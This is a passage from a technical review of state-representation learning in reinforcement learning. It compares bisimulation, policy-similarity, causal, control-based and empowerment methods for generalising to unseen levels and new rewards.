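$$\text{return on training levels} - \text{return on all levels} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\, I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's vector. In Ninja $D$ is 20. An encoder that identifies each of 200 levels perfectly has $I(Z_A;L) = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$, which makes the bound 4.6. Halving the information lowers it only to 3.3, and the gap that Raileanu and Fergus measured for PPO was 1.4. The bound is a reason to keep the level out of the actor's encoder, but it is too loose to predict a score.

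Across algorithms, an actor that encodes less information about the level doesn't reliably get a better test score. In PPO, separating the networks lowered the share of the available level information that the actor encodes from 65% to 52%, and raised both training and test scores. The separated agent also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters. But PPG and DCPG generalise better than PPO, although their separate actors encode about 76% of the level information.

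Garcin and colleagues resolve this by splitting the value information in two:

$$I(Z;V) = I(Z;V \mid L) + \big[\,I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)\,\big].$$

The first term is value information that holds within any level, such as the agent's distance from a visible enemy. The bracketed part is value information that comes from recognising the level, and raising it also raises $I(Z;L)$. PPG trains its actor to predict values on much larger batches than PPO uses, and these contain more varied situations. When the researchers varied the batch size, the scores and the actor's value information rose only with large batches. They conclude that the actor benefits from value information as long as it applies to every level.

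Additional training losses on the actor gave a similar picture:

- Data augmentation raised training and test scores for all three algorithms.
- Predicting the dynamics tended to help PPG and DCPG, which use large batches, but not PPO.
- MICo, the behavioural distance that pairs next states at random, generally lowered scores. With PPO it raised the actor's share of level information from 52% to 85%.
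- Advantage prediction made no noticeable difference.

Garcin and colleagues' separated PPO learned well without advantage prediction, which weakens Raileanu and Fergus's account of why DAAC works. Like DAAC, the separated PPO made one pass over each batch of data for the actor and nine for the critic, and this schedule may matter more than the advantage loss.

The critic still influences the actor when the two have separate networks. After separation, the actor encoded 37% more information about value, although it wasn't trained to predict values. It encoded about the same share of the available value information as before (89% and 90%), so the increase came from the observations themselves. The critic's estimates determine which actions PPO reinforces, and in these experiments they led the policy to observations with more information about value. Adding MICo to PPO's critic alone lowered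 the agent's scores, which Garcin and colleagues attribute to this effect on data collection.

### Comparing states by their best actions

Behavioural distances can also leave out value altogether. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the difference in reward in the on-policy bisimulation metric with a difference in optimal behaviour. Their policy similarity metric is

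$$d^*(x,y) = \mathrm{Dist}\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_1(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid x),\, P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid y)\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $x$ and $y$ may come from different levels. For a short list of actions, Dist is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the policy has the same action probabilities in both states and 1 if it never takes the same action.

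In the junction task, the optimal policy turns left at L and right at R, so Dist is 1. Either turn ends the episode, and the distance between final states is 0, so $d^*(L,R) = 1$. The on-policy bisimulation metric gives 0 for the same pair. The choice of action at A and B makes no difference, and if the policy takes the same action in both, $d^*(A,B) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The distance between L under a red lamp and L under a blue lamp is 0.

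Agarwal and colleagues also show that rewards can make the wrong states look alike. Suppose two levels both require action $a$ and then action $b$, and every correct action gives a reward of 1 in the first level and 3 in the second. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bisimulation distance from the first level's opening state is 3.8 to the second level's opening state and 3 to the second level's next state, where $b$ is correct. In the first level's opening state, an agent that copied its action from the nearest state in the second level would choose $b$ instead of $a$. The policy similarity metric puts the two opening states at distance 0.

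When a policy is copied from the nearest state under $d^*$, the expected discounted number of steps on which it departs from the optimal policy is at most $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance to that state. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 19, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.53. Copying this way is also impractical, because computing $d^*$ for a new level requires that level's optimal policy. The agent instead computes the distances between training levels and trains an encoder on them, in the hope that the encoder generalises to new levels.

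The training is contrastive. In the jumping task that Agarwal and colleagues use, an agent moves right towards an obstacle and has to jump at exactly the right distance from it. Take a state $y$ that is two steps before the jump in one level. In another level $\mathcal X$, the state two steps before the jump is at distance 0 from $y$, because all later actions match. The state three steps before the jump is at distance $0.81 + 0.729 = 1.54$, because the actions differ two and three steps later. The method turns each distance into a similarity $\Gamma = e^{-d^*/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a chosen scale, and takes the most similar state $\tilde x$ as the match for $y$. The loss for $y$ is

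$$-\log \frac{\Gamma(\tilde x,y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde x,y)}}{\Gamma(\tilde x,y)\,e^{\lambda s(\tilde x,y)} + \sum_{x' \neq \tilde x}\big(1-\Gamma(x',y)\big)\,e^{\lambda s(x',y)}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. Training turns the vectors of $y$ and its match towards each other and the others away. With $\beta = 1$, the state at distance 1.54 has a similarity of 0.21 and a weight of 0.79 among the states to push away. A second state at distance 0 would have a weight of 0 there, so the loss would not separate it from $y$.

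### The jumping task

The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can have 11 heights, giving 286 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained on 18 and tested on the other 268. In the "wide" arrangement the training tasks are spread out, so most test tasks lie between them. In the "narrow" arrangement they are close together, so the agent has to extrapolate. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. The data augmentation is random convolution, and the reward-based distance is the on-policy bisimulation metric of the optimal policy, trained with a loss like DBC's.

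| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and reward-based distance | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding the reward-based distance to augmentation made the agent worse in all three arrangements. In this task, that distance is 0 between states equally far from the start, even if the obstacle is right ahead in one and far away in the other. It therefore groups together states that need different actions.

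The policy similarity metric isn't enough by itself, however. On the wide arrangement, the agent solved only 17.5% of the tasks when its encoder was trained on the policy similarity metric with the DBC-like loss, and 23.1% with the reward-based distance and the contrastive loss. With augmentation alone, it solved 50.7%.

In another version of the task, the agent has to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. Random convolution hurt performance here because it trains the agent to ignore colour. The policy similarity metric separates red and green obstacles because their best actions differ, and agents trained with it solved more of the unseen red tasks. This addresses the weakness of augmentation in the traffic light example, because nobody has to decide in advance whether colour matters.

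The method needs good, though not perfect, policies for the training levels before it can compute distances. Test results stayed nearly optimal when these policies took the wrong one of the two actions up to 40% of the time, and got worse only when they acted entirely at random. A larger limitation is that the jumping agent learned by imitating optimal actions and had no critic, so these results can't show whether an encoder trained on policy similarity would also support value learning. Agarwal and colleagues did add the loss to an agent with a critic on control tasks with unseen background videos, where it raised returns, for example from 549 to 789 on walking.

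### What the critic still needs

An encoder that preserves only which actions are best can't support a critic. The policy similarity metric puts L at distance 0 from the junction N, where left is also best but gives less reward, so an agent that compares values at the fork would choose the wrong corridor, as it did under the loosest merging rule. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a gridworld, where grouping state-action pairs by policy similarity was unsuitable for learning $Q$.

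Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, go further and give the critic the level's identity. Suppose two levels look the same at some point and the first of two actions is better in both. The actions are worth 1 and 0.9 in the easy level and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. For a policy that nearly always takes the first action, a critic without the level's identity predicts the average value, 0.6. Taking the worse action in the easy level then looks 0.3 better than expected, and taking the better action in the hard level looks 0.4 worse. These errors cancel in the average update, but an agent learns from individual samples, and Liu and colleagues show that the errors can slow learning considerably. A critic given the level's identity predicts about 1 and 0.2, which removes these errors.

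One study trained PPO on 200 levels of each Procgen game and told only the critic which level the agent was in. On 600 unseen levels per game, the average score rose by 21% when the critic rescaled its features for each level and by 41% when it had a separate output for each level. These gains can't be added to Raileanu and Fergus's, because the settings differ and the scores are much lower (13.1 on StarPilot, against 36.4 for DAAC). In a walking task with 100 training terrains, the same two changes raised the return on unseen terrains from 91 to 156 and 190, respectively. When the actor also received the terrain's identity, returns collapsed in both training and testing.

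Information about level identity thus helped generalisation in the critic but harmed it in the actor. The critic can memorise levels without directly affecting performance on unseen ones because it doesn't choose actions after training. But Garcin and colleagues found that its errors and biases can still affect what the actor learns, so even a separate critic can harm the policy.

"Value-relevant" should therefore mean something different for each network. For PPO's critic, it covers whatever helps to predict the current policy's return in the training levels, including the level's identity. Two states with the same value can share a representation in the critic, but the actor may have to distinguish them because their best actions can differ. For the actor, "value-relevant" covers only differences that change which action is best, now or later, so other differences in value can be left out.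 Predicting values may still help the actor learn better features, provided that the data are varied enough for those features to hold in every level.

Only agents with separate encoders can make this division. A Q-learning agent chooses actions by comparing its value estimates, and DBC trains one encoder for both the critic and the policy. In such agents, a single representation has to support both value prediction and action selection, so it can't drop features needed to predict value, even if they mislead the policy.

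## New rewards: what a task-specific representation has discarded

An encoder that keeps only the information relevant to one reward may discard information that the next reward depends on. Suppose the rewards in the junction task change after training, and the agent reuses an encoder that outputs only the place. If the new reward is 1 for the turn that used to be wrong, the agent can still tell L from R, so it can learn the new turns and earn the full 0.9 from the start. If the reward is now 1 for turning left under a red lamp and right under a blue one, at both junctions, the agent can only guess and earns 0.45 on average, while an encoder that had kept the colour would still allow 0.9.

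The camera image still shows the lamp, so an agent can recover the colour if it keeps training its encoder. But it has to learn the colour from the new rewards, and reusing an encoder was meant to avoid that extra learning.

### The causes of a reward

Zhang and colleagues also state their recursive definition of relevance in causal terms. A causal graph has arrows from each variable, and from the action, to the variables they influence at the next step, and from variables to the reward they influence. The reward's causal ancestors are all the variables from which a path of arrows leads to it. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. The speeds of the cart and the pole are also ancestors, because they determine the later position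 and angle, so a representation that merges only bisimilar states has to include them.

The task-generalisation theorem of Zhang and colleagues states that if distances between vectors equal bisimulation distances, the representation contains information about all the causal ancestors of the reward. They conclude that the representation will work for any new reward whose ancestors are a subset of the original reward's. An encoder trained for walking should work for running, because both rewards depend on forward speed and the factors behind it. Their counterexample is picking up objects, which are unlikely to be ancestors of a walking reward, so the encoder will ignore them.

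This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The proof shows that two states are at distance 0 if they differ only in a variable that is not an ancestor, but only that the distance can be positive if they differ in an ancestor. Suppose a signal shows green, yellow or red at random at each step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for going on green and 0 otherwise. The signal causes the reward, but yellow and red are bisimilar. If a later task rewards going on yellow, its reward has the same cause as the old one, yet the encoder gives yellow and red the same vector.

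The proof also uses the metric that takes a maximum over actions, but DBC trains on the on-policy metric, which puts L and R at distance 0 under the best policy. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what an encoder may discard than for guaranteeing what it will keep.

Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on a simulated walking robot with coloured circles drifting behind it. They then froze the encoder and trained SAC on its vectors with rewards for standing and for running, using ten seeds. They report that the walking encoder was sufficient for both. The theorem predicts this, but all three rewards concern the posture and speed of one body. The test included no reward that depends on anything outside the causes of walking, so it does not measure how badly the encoder fails on such rewards.

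### Keeping what the agent can control

An alternative is to keep whatever the agent can affect, whether or not it bears on the present reward. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, illustrate this with a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A bisimulation encoder trained on opening door A keeps door A and drops door B, so it is no use when the task becomes opening door B. They sort variables into three types:

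- **Controllable** variables are those that the agent's actions influence, directly or through other variables. Both doors are examples.
- **Action-relevant** variables are beyond the agent's control but change what its actions do, such as an obstacle that may block a door.
- **Action-irrelevant** variables are the rest, such as the clock.

Their abstraction drops only the action-irrelevant variables. The table shows which new rewards each kind of encoder could serve.

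| Encoder | Open door A | Open door B | Open door A only at 1 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation, trained on door A | Yes | No | No |
| Keeps what bears on control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reward that depends on the clock is their own example of a failure, and it works just like the reward that depends on the lamp. They point out that an abstraction that served every possible reward would have to keep everything, and they assume that rewards of this kind are fairly uncommon.

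That assumption is doubtful for driving, because traffic lights are action-irrelevant in this sense but matter to the reward. The original junction task has the same problem. The agent's actions don't determine whether it arrives at L or R, and either turn ends the episode. If L and R offer the same outcomes, "went left" and "went right", an encoder that keeps only what matters for control can merge them, and the agent is back at 0.45 on the first reward.

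Wang and colleagues find out which variables influence which by predicting each variable's next value with and without each other variable. If leaving one out makes the prediction worse by more than a set threshold, they add an arrow from it to the predicted variable. Their model was about as accurate on unfamiliar states as on familiar ones, while the accuracy of models that used every variable fell by 60% to 90% in some complex environments. However, the method needs a list of separate variables, and it assumes that each variable changes independently of the others given the present state and action, which need not hold for pixels.

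### Learning control from recorded actions

Inverse models, the action-predicting networks that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added to DBC, can take images as input and need no reward. They don't train the encoder to represent the lamp as long as the agent's choices don't depend on it.

A model trained to predict the action between two consecutive observations can merge states that should stay distinct. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* gives the example of six positions in a ring, where one action moves forward and the other back. If the encoder merges each position with the one opposite, three codes remain, and the model still identifies every action correctly. The paper's method, AC-State, therefore predicts the first action taken between two observations several steps apart.

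The longer gap need not help in this ring. Every move switches the agent's position between odd and even, so the number of steps determines whether the start and end have the same parity. Given that number and data from random moves, a model with the three merged codes predicts the first action as well as one with all six positions. Parity changes at every step whatever the agent does, so it is noise for the purpose of control, but a reward for being at position 1 would depend on it.

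*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) shows that AC-State can fail to find the controllable state and adds a second loss, which requires the vectors to follow deterministic dynamics of their own. With unlimited data, any encoder that minimises the combined loss provably represents the controllable state. AC-State's original proof also covers only a narrow class of tasks. Its conditions, listed in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), include finitely many controllable states and deterministic transitions between them, which rule out continuous control.

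The policy that collects the training data also affects what a representation discards. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) trained AC-State on a two-dimensional maze with one added noise variable. The encoder largely ignored the noise when the policy was 95% independent of it, but recorded more of it at 60% and more still at 20%. If an agent turns left under a red lamp and right under a blue one, the lamp's colour predicts the action, so an inverse model, which is trained to predict actions, tends to keep it.

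### Bisimulation with control in place of reward

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, combine an inverse model with the recursion of a bisimulation metric. They first train a one-step inverse encoder $\psi$, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary information. They then train a second encoder to match the distance

$$d(s_1,s_2) = (1-c)\,\|\psi(s_1)-\psi(s_2)\|_1 + c\,\mathbb{E}_a\Big[W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\,P(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big)\Big],$$

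where $a$ is a random action, $c$ sets the weight of the future, and the Wasserstein term measures next states by the same distance. The difference in $\psi$ stands where a bisimulation metric has the difference in reward. The recursion makes up for the inverse model's short sight. A wall next to the agent changes what a step does, so $\psi$ registers it at once. A wall five steps away doesn't, but it affects the later states, and the distance includes it at a discount. Because the distance doesn't rely on rewards, the encoder can learn from reward-free data, where an ordinary bisimulation encoder would collapse.

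Rudolph and colleagues trained the encoder on random play, used it to initialise an agent, and then continued training with rewards. In a grid world, a point maze and a simulator of real buildings, with five seeds each, the agent learned from fewer samples than agents pretrained with a one-step or multi-step inverse model, reconstruction or contrastive learning, and than agents with no pretraining. Its advantage grew when video played behind the maze. All these tasks consist of reaching a place past obstacles, so the experiments show that a representation based on control is useful for navigation, but are weaker evidence about other kinds of reward. The researchers consider the one-step model the main weakness, because anything it misses may also be missing from the final representation.

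### Empowerment and the maze with two rewards

Bastankhah and colleagues also remove the need for a suitable dataset by having the agent collect its own data while trying to increase its empowerment. Empowerment measures how many behaviours an agent can carry out that an observer could tell apart by their results. The agent picks a skill, which is a label that selects a policy, and follows that policy. A network predicts the skill from the starting state and a later state. The agent learns skills that are easy to predict, and the network's encodings of the two states become the representation.

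The lamp looks the same whichever skill the agent used, so encoding it doesn't help the network. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the smallest encodings that support the best guess leave out everything that neither responds to the agent nor affects what it can do. They also prove that the encoding of the later state keeps everything relevant to control, provided that the relevant dynamics are deterministic and that any two states can be reached from some common state in a fixed number of steps. Without such conditions, the two encodings together can miss differences relevant to control.

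The tests used noise that persisted from step to step in a point maze, a four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera. The representation varied at least about a thousand times as much with the relevant variables as with the noise. In all three environments, agents trained on the frozen representation earned more reward than agents trained on the raw, noisy observations.

Their comparison with bisimulation used DBC's code in a two-dimensional maze with five noise variables. When the reward was the negative distance to a fixed goal, the encoder responded to both coordinates. When the reward depended only on the $x$ coordinate, the encoder became much less sensitive to $y$. A bisimulation encoder is meant to do this, but the lost sensitivity would hurt an agent whose next reward depended on $y$. The researchers did not train agents on a second reward, so the experiment does not show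 how large that harm would be.

The bisimulation encoder also kept noise that persisted from step to step, though it mostly ignored noise redrawn at every step. Bastankhah and colleagues trace this failure to DBC's dynamics model, which learned to predict the next noise value from the current one. Two observations that differed only in noise therefore had different predicted futures, although the exact bisimulation metric would put them at distance 0. An encoder trained on one reward can thus lose a coordinate that a later task needs while keeping irrelevant noise.

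### Many rewards at once

A representation can also be trained for a family of rewards, rather than for one reward or none. In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider tasks in which the agent has to reach a given goal state. They apply the on-policy distance to pairs of state and goal, so that two pairs are close if they pose equivalent tasks. They also train a state encoder $\psi$ so that $\psi(g) - \psi(s)$ matches the code for the pair. An agent that has seen one example of a task can add the same difference to the encoding of a new starting state, for example to do to a radish what was done to a carrot. In simulated manipulation, this method did better than other self-supervised representations.

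Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also state that the representation suffices for any reward that depends only on the state. If so, it can't be made compact by dropping noise such as the lamp's colour, because an agent whose goal is "at L under a red lamp" has to see that colour.

Other methods learn features from reward-free data and assume that every later reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. For a fixed policy, the discounted sum of rewards is then the same weighted sum of discounted features, so

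$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \phi(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big].$$

Given a new reward, the agent only has to estimate $w$ from a few states with known rewards. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) calls agents of this broad type behavioural foundation models. Their features still limit which rewards they can represent. The junction task with one lamp has eight situations and two actions, so a reward function consists of 16 numbers, and ten features can express only a ten-dimensional subspace of these functions. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that, in general, a vector of fixed length can only approximate the space of rewards.

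The approximation can be good. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Touati and colleagues on simulated robots, in which one such method reached about 80% of the performance of agents fully trained on each task. The training data came from algorithms built to explore widely, which favours such methods.

### New goals and reusable skills

An agent may fail on new combinations of start and goal even if its representation discards nothing. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to copy recorded actions, given the current state and a goal taken from later in the same recording. In their mazes, each recording covered at most four cells, but the test goals were further away, so the agent had to join pieces of different recordings.

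They added a self-prediction loss whose target is the vector of a state a random number of steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the target is about 100 steps ahead on average. The loss makes the vectors of states that lead to one another similar. A distant goal therefore has a similar vector to a waypoint on the route to it, and the policy heads for the waypoint first.

| Average success rate | Copying alone | With one-step self-prediction | With long-range self-prediction |
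|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with sensor readings | 21% | 23% | 33% |
| Three tasks with images | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| All eight | 26% | 26% | 35% |

Predicting one step ahead barely helped here, and the gain on images was small. In the largest mazes, no method reached the distant goals. Lawson and colleagues trained the encoder without rewards, so their result concerns how a representation arranges states, not which variables it keeps.

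*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), a manuscript on research that ended in 2021, formalises the trade-off between reuse and control when states are grouped together. A policy learned on the groups in one task carries over to a second task only in states whose group also occurred in the first. Coarser groups overlap more between tasks, but each merger rules out policies that act differently in the merged states. The paper proves that if one abstraction permits a strictly better policy than another, that policy must act differently in some pair of states that the other abstraction merges.

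Vereecken and colleagues group states by predicted outcomes, which are features relevant to rewards in many tasks. This abstraction allows optimal transfer in a restricted class of tasks, but often covers only part of a new task. They therefore use it to define skills, such as unlocking a door of any colour, which the agent learns from demonstrations and can use wherever they apply. These skills sped up learning considerably in unseen tasks.

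### Choosing what to keep

When the reward is fixed and observations contain much irrelevant detail, the reward is the right guide to what a representation should keep, provided the agent receives it often enough to learn from. Suppose an agent can open and shut twenty doors, but its task depends only on door A. A representation built for that task needs to distinguish only two door states, while one that keeps everything the agent can control must distinguish $2^{20}$, about a million. Bastankhah and colleagues, who favour control-based representations, also consider bisimulation well suited to a single known reward.

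If the later tasks are unknown but will concern things the agent can move, reach or open, it is better to keep the controllable part of the state, which the encoder can learn from data without rewards. This works poorly where rewards depend on signals that the agent can only watch, such as traffic lights. Designers of a driving agent would have to add a loss that retains the lights, either by predicting rewards from several driving tasks or by reconstructing part of the image. Reconstructing the whole image makes sense when even the kind of reward is unknown, although the representation must then also encode details such as trees and clouds.
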